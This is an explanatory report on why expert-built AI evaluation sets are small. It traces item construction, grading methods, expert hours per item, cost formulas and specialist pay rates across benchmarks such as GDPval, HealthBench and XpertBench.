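# Why expert-built AI evaluation sets are small: the cost of specialist hours and the trade-off against coverage

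## What expert-built evaluation sets are and how small they are

An evaluation set, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that researchers give to an AI model to measure what it can do. An item is one question or task plus whatever a grader needs to judge the answer. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right or its average mark across them. In an expert-built set, people qualified in the field have written, answered or checked the items. These might be physicians for a medical set or fund accountants for a financial one.

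Much of the evidence on whether AI systems can do skilled work comes from expert-built evaluation sets, most of which are small. A set of realistic professional tasks often has between fifty and a few hundred items, while a general-knowledge test can have many thousands.

### What one item contains

The simplest item is a multiple-choice question plus the letter of the correct option. Items modelled on professional work contain much more. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a set of healthcare and finance tasks, describes one in which the prompt is a short message from a colleague at a firm that prepares reports for investment funds. The colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first reports from going out today. The message comes with 13 files, including the firm's policy on which price sources to trust, several price lists, the exported reports and two emails.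 It gives no hint that somebody has entered a share price in South African cents as though it were in rand, which makes a holding worth about $260,000 appear to be worth $26 million.

Finley and colleagues supply a rubric for grading the model's memo. It lists the criteria that a good answer to that item must meet, and the fund item has 20. One criterion requires the memo to state the size of the overstatement, within a tolerance. Another requires it to say that the reports should be held back until someone has corrected the price, and a third penalises a false alarm about a holding whose price is right.

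Rubrics vary in form. DAYJOB's criteria are yes-or-no statements, and an attempt passes only if it meets every one. In HealthBench, a medical set that OpenAI released in 2025, each criterion carries points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that these points can be negative, so a bad enough statement lowers the score. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) settled on 30 criteria per case for *ClinConsensus*, a set of Chinese clinical cases, after a pilot, because too few criteria missed the substance of a case and too many covered minor details.

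Many items also include a reference answer, which is the expert's own answer or finished work. A grader compares the model's output with it. It may be a single number or a whole set of drawings. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) combines in each item a written brief, the input files and the deliverable a freelancer produced for that brief. Some sets have both a reference answer and a rubric. For ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), specialists submitted a prompt with a reference answer, and each task then got a rubric, most with 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints.

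### How graders mark the answers

The cheapest grading method is exact match, in which a program marks the model's answer right if it matches the reference answer. This suits MMLU, the multiple-choice test introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), because each answer is one letter. It suits physics less well, since the same formula can take many equivalent forms. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based grader that gave no credit for P/(3√6) where the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of research calculations, avoids this by adding numerical values to problems whose answers are formulas, so that the answer becomes a number that is hard to guess.

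A legal brief or a slide deck has no single correct form, so someone has to read it to grade it. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Mazeika and colleagues also graded by hand, after trying detailed rubrics and finding that a deliverable could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Their graders instead judged whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

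The alternative is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, usually using a rubric or reference answer. A judge costs far less than a professional but is less accurate. On the public GDPval tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is narrow, but OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the automated grader as less reliable than the experts and no replacement for them. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. When deciding whether an answer met a criterion, GPT-4.1 scores about 0.71 against physicians' verdicts on macro-F1, a measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and reaches 1 when the judge always agrees with them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check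 on 6,200 physician grades and got nearly the same figure.

Many sets use more than one grading method within a single item. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks that a model carries out inside an electronic patient-record system, split into 670 checkpoints. Code checks whether the model ordered the right drug at the right dose. Where the model reports a clinical risk score, a hybrid grader extracts the figure from its text and compares it with a score computed from the record. A model judge grades the reasoning and the written notes as pass, partial or fail.

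### Why the authors have to be qualified

A realistic task usually depends on a detail that only a practitioner would think to include. In another DAYJOB item, an urgent-care clinician asks for a quick read of the laboratory results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's palsy", a usually harmless weakness of the face. The chart also records slightly slurred speech and neck pain after the patient moved heavy furniture. The rubric requires the model to rule out a tear in an artery before any discharge. A layperson could write a question about Bell's palsy but probably wouldn't know to include the two details that should stop the discharge.

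Recognising a wrong answer takes the same knowledge, and web search does not replace it. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, during its construction, highly skilled people from outside the field spent an average of over half an hour per question with free use of the web and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%. An unqualified checker on such a set would pass many wrong answers and reject many right ones.

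Expertise in the right general field may not be enough. Ansari and colleagues re-examined six physics sets by sending each problem to a physicist in its own subfield. Most of the apparent model errors came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. In the three sets drawn from public exercises and examinations, this was true of 148 of the 152 cases they audited. The other three sets were written by specialists but also had faults. In one set of 50 problems on condensed-matter theory, the auditors repaired 29 and removed one. This kind of item therefore needs a qualified author, but that doesn't guarantee the item is sound, and a second qualified reader adds to the cost. Such readers are also hard to find. Ansari and colleagues audited only 56 of the 70 research-level challenges in CritPt because they lacked the people and expertise to check the rest.

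### How many items the sets hold

The table lists some widely used and recent sets from largest to smallest. It includes MMLU for historical context. Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing and graduate admission exams.

| Set | Year | Items | What one item is | Who wrote the items | Source |
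|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 15,908 | Multiple-choice question | Students collected existing questions | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| HealthBench | 2025 | 5,000 | Short health conversation that needs a reply | Largely language models; 262 physicians wrote the rubrics | Zheng and colleagues |
| ClinConsensus | 2026 | 2,500 | Open-ended clinical case | 141 physicians, including reviewers | Zheng and colleagues |
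| XpertBench | 2026 | 1,346 | Open-ended professional problem | Over 1,000 specialists in seven domains | *Xpertbench* |
| GDPval, full set | 2025 | 1,320 | Piece of office work, about 7 hours | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| GPQA | 2023 | 448 | Multiple-choice question | Specialists in three sciences | *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* |
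| Remote Labor Index | 2025 | 240 | Freelance project, median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 | Mostly experienced freelancers | Mazeika and colleagues |
| GDPval, public subset | 2025 | 220 | As in the full set | As in the full set | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| PhysicianBench | 2026 | 100 | Multi-step task in patient records | Physicians, with 11 on the review panel | Liu and colleagues |
| DAYJOB, finance | 2026 | 80 | Work assignment, about 16.6 hours | Finance professionals | Finley and colleagues |
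| DAYJOB, healthcare | 2026 | 50 | Work assignment, about 13.6 hours | Healthcare professionals | Finley and colleagues |
| TheoPhysEval | 2026 | 50 | Research calculation, about a day or less for a world expert | Invited physicists | Chandra and colleagues |

The hours in the table are the time a professional needs to complete an item, which is separate from the time an author needs to build it.

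Evaluation sets generally have fewer items when the tasks are longer and the authors' expertise is rarer. Task length and rarity of expertise tend to increase together, so the table alone is not enough to tell which one makes a set smaller. MMLU and GPQA come closest to separating them because both use multiple-choice questions with four options and one correct answer. Students gathered 15,908 existing questions for MMLU, while specialists wrote 448 new ones for GPQA.

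Medicine gives a rough comparison in the other direction, since all the work needs clinical expertise but the tasks get longer. *InclusionMed* (2026), which combines several medical sets into one index, includes 525 conversations with clinicians from HealthBench Professional, the 100 record-system tasks of PhysicianBench, 75 multistage administrative cases from CHI-Bench, and 22 computational research tasks that form the health portion of a wider set. It also has 312 diagnostic cases, which is a lot for such demanding material, but its team adapted them from case records already published in a medical journal.

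This comparison isn't controlled, because the teams behind these sets had different budgets and aims. The pattern also has exceptions. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects on average than DAYJOB but also has more of them, largely because freelancers sold work they had already finished.

These sets also have few tasks in individual fields, even when their totals are large. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, but only 30 for each occupation, and its public subset has five for each. XpertBench has 1,346 tasks but only 75 in healthcare. The set by Chandra and colleagues has two problems in particle physics. MMLU, by contrast, has at least 100 test questions in each of its 57 subjects.

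### The exceptions, and the arithmetic behind them

HealthBench is the obvious counterexample, with 5,000 items that all involved physicians. Zheng and colleagues, comparing it with their own set, count 48,562 rubric criteria from 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation. But language models generated most of the conversations, so for most items the physicians had to supply only the criteria, and a model does the grading. OpenAI's 2026 follow-up, HealthBench Professional, used conversations that doctors had written and several levels of physician scoring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. That set has 525 items, about a tenth as many. Despite the original's size, the *InclusionMed* team left it out of their index because it barely separated the eight models they tested.

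Another way to build a larger set is to use one rubric for many samples. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 samples of long professional writing, such as case summaries and clinical notes, with one rubric for each of 11 types of task. The rubric for summarising legal cases took over ten hours of expert effort, but it is used for 100 cases.

The number of items in an evaluation set equals the budget divided by the cost per item. Suppose a team can pay for 1,000 expert hours. If each item takes two hours to build, including checks and the drafts that reviewers reject, the team gets 500 items. At 20 hours per item, it gets 50.

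Most of the large sets in the table reached their size by keeping the work per item small. MMLU's students spent little time on each question because other people had already written it, and HealthBench's physicians started from an existing conversation. For ClinConsensus, by contrast, physicians spent roughly 8 to 16 hours writing each case, and independent review took another two to four. Alibaba, the company behind it, produced 2,500 cases this way.

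## How many expert hours one item takes

The reported hours per item vary widely. Each ClinConsensus case took physicians about 10 to 20 hours, including review. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about three hours for each of its Chinese legal questions. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of open-ended research questions, reports a total that works out to about 28 hours per prompt.

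Some of this spread reflects real differences in the work, and the rest arises because teams count different things. Here, hours per item means all the expert hours spent building a set, divided by the number of items that pass review, so it includes time spent on discarded drafts.

### The stages an item passes through

The first hours go to choosing who will write the item. In *Xpertbench*, specialists had to pass an examination in their field and then write or annotate a trial task. A senior specialist reviewed the trial tasks, and weak ones were sent back or rejected. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes recruiting people who could read the logs of several language models working together and find where a run went wrong. The researchers interviewed freelancers about how they would approach this, gave them sample logs to annotate,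 and checked the results by hand, and three people passed.

The time spent vetting an author is spread across the items that author writes, so it adds more to each item when the author writes only a few. XpertBench allows each specialist at most three prompts, to keep the set varied. If vetting an author takes three hours (an assumed figure), it adds an hour per prompt when the author writes three prompts and six minutes per prompt when the author writes 30.

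Drafting usually starts from the author's own work. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of 120 workplace tasks, each author picks a job from their own role and supplies real input files. Shi and colleagues' lawyers start from court judgments and law-firm records. They leave out facts, add irrelevant complaints and have the client misuse legal terms, because real clients do all of this. They also remove names and other identifying details by hand.

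Some drafts also need engineers. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an engineering team turns the expert's written task into a working software environment and writes the code that grades it. If the engineers find a gap in the task's logic, they send it back to the expert. The engineers' time raises the cost of the task but doesn't add to the expert hours.

The next step, producing the reference answer, takes nearly all the time in some sets. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can read a PDF and fill in a fixed list of fields. The documents already exist and one list serves every document of the same type, so most of the human work is finding the correct values. For a company's annual or quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the list has 369 fields and takes eight hours to fill in.

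A rubric can involve experts besides those who write it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) involved 14 clinicians. Seven wrote criteria, two set the scope of the tasks, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. Every criterion that contains a medical claim needs at least one traceable source, and the same claim can't earn points twice within an item.

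The review process varies even more. Shi and colleagues had a second lawyer read each draft blind and pass disagreements to senior colleagues. Law professors then audited a random 20% of the finished set. Sharma and colleagues used three people per item. The first wrote the prompt and rubric, the second sent comments until both were satisfied, and the third independently checked the final version.

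A stricter check is to have someone do the task. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set whose authors include former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers, did this for 96 tasks, a fifth of the total. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed a task completed it from scratch. They found a minor fault in the prompt, rubric or accompanying data in 10% of the tasks. Each task took an average of 1.37 hours, so finding roughly ten faults took about 130 hours.

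A draft that fails review is revised or dropped. *Continual Learning Exam* assigns two reviewers at random and admits a task only if both accept it. If each reviewer independently accepted 70% of drafts (again an assumed figure), only 49% would pass at the first attempt. The rest would go back to their authors for revision, which would add drafting time, but few would need to be dropped for good.

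A sound item can still be rejected for being too easy. For ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues had experts grade three models' answers to each candidate case, and dropped the case if the combined score exceeded 50%. A filter like this rejects more drafts as models improve, even if the case writers work as well as before.

Few teams publish enough data to calculate what fraction of drafts reach the final set. *OfficeTown* (2026), which used 71 specialists from eight professional domains, does. Its construction records cover 1,051 candidate tasks, and the final set has 406, or about 39%. This fraction can't be calculated for XpertBench, because its initial pool is "over 1,000" prompts and its final set has 1,346.

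### From hours to a number of items

Two formulas connect these stages to the size of a set:

hours per item = (drafting hours + review hours) ÷ kept share

number of items = budget ÷ (hourly cost × hours per item)

Drafting hours here include time spent on the reference answer, the rubric and any revisions. Dividing by the share of drafts accepted spreads the time spent on rejected drafts over the accepted ones.

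Suppose drafting an item takes six hours, five reviewers each spend half an hour on the draft, half of the drafts pass review, and expert time costs $100 an hour. Each draft then takes 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 hours, and each accepted item requires 8.5 ÷ 0.5 = 17 hours. An accepted item therefore costs $1,700, so a budget of $200,000 buys about 117 items.

The next table changes one input at a time, first making it twice as favourable and then twice as unfavourable.

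| Input | Starting value | Items if twice as favourable | Items if twice as unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting time | 6 hours | 181 (3 hours) | 68 (12 hours) |
| Total review time | 2.5 hours | 137 (1.25 hours) | 90 (5 hours) |
| Kept share | 50% | 235 (100%) | 58 (25%) |
| Hourly cost | $100 | 235 ($50) | 58 ($200) |

The share of drafts kept and the hourly cost matter most, because each scales the whole cost of an item. Drafting time comes next, since it makes up 71% of the hours spent on each draft. Review matters least in this example, even with five reviews per draft. If the share of drafts kept fell to OfficeTown's 39% and nothing else changed, each item would take 22 hours instead of 17, and the budget would buy about 90 items.

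Feedback that rescues drafts is easy to justify. An extra hour of comments on every draft raises the time per draft from 8.5 to 9.5 hours, but the time per kept item stays about the same if the share of drafts kept rises from 50% to 56%. Cutting review to save money can instead raise costs if authors then learn too late what the reviewers want.

The simple formula also counts the same hours for rejected and accepted drafts, though a draft rejected early takes fewer. If reviewers accept half the drafts, there is one rejected draft for every accepted one. If they reject it after the first half-hour review, it has taken 6.5 hours instead of 8.5, and the total per accepted item falls from 17 hours to 15. If they reject it after a one-hour outline and a half-hour check, it has taken only 1.5 hours. The total then falls to 10 hours per item, and the same $200,000 pays for 200 items.

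Some faults can't show up that early, though, and these late rejections waste the most expert hours. Zheng and colleagues' difficulty filter needs a finished case and rubric, since models have to answer the case before anyone can tell that it is too easy. The faults that APEX-Agents' experts found showed up only when someone did the whole task.

Vetting adds three hours per author, as assumed above. If each author writes three drafts, each draft takes 9.5 hours and each surviving item takes 19, so the budget covers 105 items.

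### Time to do, time to build and time to label

Published hours can refer to any of three quantities:

- Time to do a task is how long a qualified person needs to complete it.
- Time to build an item is the hours per item calculated above.
- Time to label is how long an expert needs to judge or annotate something that already exists, such as a model's answer.

The time an expert needs to do a task is easy to confuse with the time needed to build a test item from it, partly because the two can be the same. A skilled lawyer needs over ten hours to summarise one of the complex legal cases in the set by Ruan and colleagues. Their shared rubric also took about ten hours to build, but that is only about six minutes per case.

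Building a task can take much longer than doing it. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a set of 130 web-search tasks, took at least 1,000 hours of human labour, or about 7.7 hours per task, including programming an automatic judge for each one. When seven people tried 30 of the tasks, even the longest took less than two hours. The reverse happens when an author already has a finished piece of work to submit, which may have taken days to produce but takes only an afternoon to turn into an item.

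Task times are also often estimates. APEX-Agents' experts estimated that the 96 re-done tasks would take 1.70 hours on average, about 24% more than the 1.37 hours they took. The 33% overestimate published with the set compares the 1.37 hours with the average estimate for all the tasks, 1.82 hours.

Labelling tends to be quicker, but the hours multiply when several experts label the same item. MP-Bench, a set by In and colleagues, has 289 logs of runs by teams of language models. Annotators mark whether each step in a log helped cause the failure, and for each failing step they explain why and describe what the model should have done. Each annotator took about 31 minutes per longer log (33 steps on average) and 14 minutes per shorter one (eight steps on average). All three annotators labelled every log, which took 346 expert-hours in total, or 1.2 hours per log.

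Using a single annotator would have cut that to 115 hours, but the labels would have been much less informative. Of the steps marked as a cause of failure, 56% were marked by only one of the three annotators. Simpler judgments take less time. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), three clinical doctoral students took about two minutes to assess a medical question with two model answers.

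Two medical projects started from existing material, which puts the work between labelling and building items from scratch. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for existing patient encounters. They spent 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapted HealthBench cases for Japan. The plan allowed 60 minutes of physician time per case, with 30 for creation and 15 for each of two reviewers.

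The table groups the reported figures by what they measure. The totals for ClinConsensus, PLawBench, APEX-Agents and GDPval are each an average multiplied by the number of items. None of these sets is mainly about mathematics or biology.

| Set | What the hours cover | Items | Total hours | Hours each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | Building: prompts and rubrics, three people per item | 101 | Over 2,800 | About 28 | Sharma and colleagues |
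| ClinConsensus | Building: writing and reviewing cases | 2,500 | 25,000–50,000, if the range holds throughout | 10–20 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Mind2Web 2 | Building: tasks and automatic judges | 130 | At least 1,000 | At least 7.7 | *Mind2Web 2* |
| PLawBench | Building: questions and reference answers, with checks | 850 | About 2,550 | About 3 | Shi and colleagues |
| ExtractBench | Building: reference answers for existing documents | 35 | 67.9 | 1.9 | Ferguson and colleagues |
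| JHealthBench-L | Building: adapting existing cases (planned time) | 80 | About 80 | 1 | *JHealthBench-L* |
| Clinical rubrics | Building: rubrics for existing encounters | 3,108 | 919 | 0.3 | *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* |
| MP-Bench | Labelling: three experts per log | 289 | 346 | 1.2 | In and colleagues |
| APEX-Agents, sample | Doing: measured | 96 | About 130 | 1.37 | *APEX-Agents* |
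| GDPval, full set | Doing: reported by the experts | 1,320 | About 11,400 | 8.63 | Patwardhan and colleagues |

Within medicine alone, the time to build an item ranges from 18 minutes to 20 hours. Much of the difference comes from what the physicians started with. The clinicians who wrote the 18-minute rubrics already had a patient encounter to work from, and JHealthBench-L's physicians had a complete item to adapt. ClinConsensus's physicians had to write a scenario or rework a real case into one, and each case also needed a reference answer and 30 criteria.

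ResearchRubrics has the highest figure but the loosest definition of an expert. Sharma and colleagues count people with a strong background in science or engineering who are good at designing tasks and work in domains they know. They don't require a specialist in each prompt's subject. The set took 2,800 hours, or about an hour for each of its 2,593 criteria, so careful prompts and rubrics can take a lot of labour even when the people are easier to find.

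PLawBench's three hours look low for work by qualified lawyers and doctoral students. Shi and colleagues give the figure for writing and checking the questions and reference answers, so the rubrics, which have about 14 criteria for a typical question, may have taken extra time. The question writers also started from real judgments, so they didn't have to invent cases.

The pay also looks low. Shi and colleagues estimate the labour cost at over 100 RMB per question, which implies a wage of at least 33 RMB an hour, or a little under $5. They describe their payments as in line with the market. The medical students in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* received 100 RMB for about an hour. Shi and colleagues' true wage could be higher than the minimum, but they would have to pay about 300 RMB per question to match that rate.

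In ExtractBench, the average time per document is a poor guide to how long any one document took. Ferguson and colleagues report 67.9 hours for 35 documents, an average of 1.9 hours each (their table gives 2.7, which doesn't match the total). Seven SEC filings took 56.1 of those hours, while the other 28 documents took 11.8 hours, or about 25 minutes each.

For a team planning a similar set, the number of different things the expert has to get right would be a better guide to cost than the amount of reading. The credit agreements in the set average 137 pages but have only 13 fields to fill in, and they took about 0.3 hours each. The SEC filings average 60 pages but have 369 fields, and they took eight hours each. A budget based on the 1.9-hour average would run out quickly if the next batch were all SEC filings.

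### GDPval: the value of the work and the cost of the set

GDPval has the most fully described construction process of these sets, but its hour figures are the easiest to misread. Patwardhan and colleagues required task writers to have at least four years of experience in their occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set. Each of the 44 occupations had at least five qualified professionals.

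Each author supplied a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, meaning the finished work that answers the request. Both came from real work in the author's job. The author also matched the request to the tasks listed for that occupation in O\*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. This let OpenAI check that the set covered a broad range of each occupation's work.

OpenAI's models screened every submission first. They flagged tasks that didn't fit the occupation, tasks that people wouldn't do mainly on a computer, tasks that looked like five minutes' work, and missing files. Authors could disregard these flags. Human review then had at least three stages:

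- A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements.
- A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether the task was representative, and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given.
- A third expert sent comments back to the author until the task met the standard.

Each task had at least three human reviews and five on average, so the 1,320 tasks needed about 6,600 reviews. Most of the reviewers had also written tasks. OpenAI's researchers began by reading every task to find the people who consistently wrote good ones, then trained them as reviewers and later promoted the best to lead reviewers. No published total includes the researchers' time.

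The mean time to complete a task in the full set is 8.63 hours and the median is four hours, with a range from 15 minutes to 605 hours. At that mean, the 1,320 tasks take about 11,400 hours in total, and the longest task accounts for about 5% of that. The paper's main text gives an average of 7 hours, which is closer to one of its figures for the public subset, 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours).

Patwardhan and colleagues also put a dollar value on each task by multiplying its estimated completion time by the median hourly wage for the occupation. The mean is $391.44, so the whole set contains about $517,000 worth of work.

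Employers would pay roughly $517,000, at median wages, to have all 1,320 GDPval tasks done once. The cost of building the set is a different figure, and it could be lower in one respect because the deliverables came from real work. Where an author could reuse a finished spreadsheet or report, an employer or client had already paid for most of the hours spent making it.

The cost must be higher in other respects. The $517,000 doesn't include vetting, writing the requests, preparing the files, revising and reviewing the tasks, or any drafts that failed. The wages are probably too low as well, since Patwardhan and colleagues note that their experts were more experienced than the median worker and would cost more. The experts who wrote the tasks reported the completion times, and other professionals in the occupation checked and corrected them.

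Reviewing the tasks during construction could take about as long as doing them. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how long a construction review took, but they found that graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's deliverable the first time they saw a task. If construction reviews took as long, 6,600 of them would take about 12,000 hours, slightly more than doing all the tasks. At half an hour each, they would take 3,300 hours.

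The earlier formula gives a possible range if we assume that preparing the request and files takes three hours, each task gets five half-hour reviews, and half the drafts survive. If every deliverable already existed, an item would take (3 + 2.5) ÷ 0.5 = 11 hours, and the full set about 14,500. If every author had to produce the deliverable from scratch, an item would take (3 + 8.63 + 2.5) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 28 hours, and the full set about 37,000.

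## What specialist time costs and why it is scarce

The worked example above uses a rate of $100 per expert hour. Actual rates range from under $10 to $500 or more, so the same 17-hour item could cost $136 or $8,500.

### What experts earn, by field

Most public figures on specialist pay come from marketplaces such as Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake, which recruit professionals as contractors for AI developers. In October 2026, Bloomberg found recruiters advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A year earlier, Mercor's listings ran from $20 to $185 an hour. Surge AI offered up to $1,000 for start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, according to an earlier Bloomberg report cited in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar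 Gig Economy*.

The "up to" figures are advertised maximums, and typical pay is much lower. Business Insider reported that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the company's average pay at $95 an hour in September 2025. It also found a Mercor project paying $16.

These adverts mostly describe the work as training AI models. One that covers evaluation, *Geophysics Expert* on AITraining.jobs, offers a mineral-exploration geophysicist $80 to $90 an hour to design and review benchmarks for Mercor. Reports of what companies have paid are rarer. The Information describes a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer doctorate-level biology questions. Each question took about two hours, so each answer cost about $200.

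*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists, then uses that maximum to estimate how much its method saves when checking a model judge against doctors. The method needs 25 fewer five-minute annotations, which saves $1,042 at $500 an hour but only about $198 at Mercor's average rate.

At the other end of the pay range, *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a medical training and evaluation project at the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, paid ten licensed physicians about $8 an hour. The physicians, who had at least five years of practice, compared two answers to a medical question against a rubric. They received $4 per comparison, which took about 30 minutes. Geng and colleagues call this pay competitive and well above the usual rate for annotating text.

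The last column below shows how many items $200,000 would buy at each rate if every item took 17 hours. It excludes the marketplace's fee.

| Who | Hourly rate | Kind of figure | Source | Items for $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | $500 | Ceiling, cited second-hand | Unell and colleagues | 23 |
| Civil rights lawyers | $400 | Advertised ceiling | PYMNTS | 29 |
| Condensed-matter physicists | $170 | Advertised | PYMNTS | 69 |
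| Software engineers | $120 | Advertised ceiling | PYMNTS | 98 |
| Biology PhDs | $100 | Paid | The Information | 117 |
| All Mercor contractors | $95 | Average given by the company | Business Insider | 123 |
| Geophysicist | $80–90 | Advertised | AITraining.jobs | 130–147 |
| Physicians, ProMedical | About $8 | Paid per comparison | Geng and colleagues | 1,470 |

Job boards cover more fields than the news reports but show only what platforms advertise. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* takes the median rate on each platform over four weeks to 4 December 2026. The gaps between platforms are wide:

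| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

Some of the spread comes from where the platforms hire. In the category of law, medicine and finance, the highest median is 25 times the lowest across all roles, and 12.5 times across only those open to US residents. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects different work, since the category is loose enough to include the geophysicist.

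A team can afford a far larger evaluation set if it hires specialists in a country where pay is lower. One physician would need about 398 hours to read all 795 of ProMedical's test cases, which would cost $3,180 at $4 a case or about $71,600 at $180 an hour, the highest platform median for medicine. This saving is easiest in physics or mathematics, where the right answer is the same everywhere. A lawyer trained in one country can't readily write items about another's law, and clinical guidelines also differ between countries, so a team testing American practice has to pay something closer to American rates.

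### Why a higher rate does not buy unlimited hours

Some subfields have very few specialists to hire, which is partly why Ansari and colleagues had to leave some of CritPt's physics problems unchecked.

Qualified people also tend to have other jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a hospital paediatrician in San Francisco who logs ten hours a week through Mercor. At that pace, 50 items at 17 hours each would take one paediatrician 85 weeks. Ten paediatricians could finish in under nine weeks, but the team would have to find, vet and train all ten.

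Specialists usually seem to do this work for only a few hours a week. Mercor was paying out over $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot, which at $95 an hour is about 15,800 hours of work a day. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts the number of people Mercor paid at around 30,000 a few months later. That averages less than four hours per person per week, though this is rough and the figures are from different months.

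The people with the most hours to sell may not be the ones a team most wants. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers taking on extra jobs after hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them will be excellent, but a set meant to reflect a senior surgeon's judgement needs senior surgeons, who have few spare hours and other options that pay well.

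Some experts turn the work down for reasons other than pay. Outsource Accelerator describes an academic who believed that a Mercor contract would give Mercor's clients free use of her past and future papers. When she asked for a change, an AI assistant told her to accept the clause or decline the contract. Mercor says the contract covers only intellectual property used in a project.

### Screening and review: the case of XpertBench

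ByteDance recruited experts for *Xpertbench* through direct registration, referrals and outside vendors. Every expert had at least three years of practical experience, and about 61% came from leading Chinese universities and research institutions. Candidates also had to pass the field examination and the trial task described earlier. The trial used the same instructions as the real work, so it tested the skill the project needed. Those who passed then received training in how a professional task differs from an examination question.

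Once written, the exam can run without a specialist, but a senior specialist has to read each candidate's trial task. ByteDance gives no pass rate, but fewer than 10% of GDPval applicants ended up contributing tasks. If one candidate in ten passes and a senior specialist spends half an hour on each trial (both figures are assumed), finding each accepted author takes five hours of a senior specialist's time. XpertBench allowed at most three prompts per author, so its 1,346 tasks needed at least 449 authors. Finding that many would take about 2,245 senior hours before they wrote any of the benchmark's tasks.

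A large pool of credentialed specialists may yield few items, so its size is a poor guide to how many a team will end up with. XpertBench's pool included 163 people with medical licences, who could have submitted up to 489 prompts between them, but the final set has only 75 healthcare tasks. Some licence holders may have submitted nothing, and others may have had prompts rejected as too easy, too unusual or too subjective to grade.

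The people who review the work are scarcer than those who write it, since they have to know the field at least as well. In XpertBench, at least one other expert from the same field checked every rubric, and senior specialists rechecked about 30% of the tasks. Before using a model judge, ByteDance also had experts grade a baseline model's answers and senior experts check those grades. This took so much labour that the team did it for only 245 tasks, 18% of the set, which included too few healthcare and computer science tasks to report separate scores for either field.

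Better pay can attract more applicants, but each applicant gives the same senior people more to read. A team can promote its best authors to reviewers, as OpenAI did for GDPval, but those authors then have less time to write.

### Competition from training data

AI companies also buy specialists' time to improve their models. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a *Time* investigation that put each major lab's spending on human-made training data at roughly $1 billion a year. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) reports that Handshake's annualised revenue from this business rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

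These sums are much larger than the cost of an evaluation set. The highest estimate above for building GDPval was about 37,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $3.7 million, less than 0.4% of one lab's reported annual spending on training data. University groups have to compete for specialists with buyers of that size. A shortage of money can't be the main reason the labs' own evaluation sets are small.

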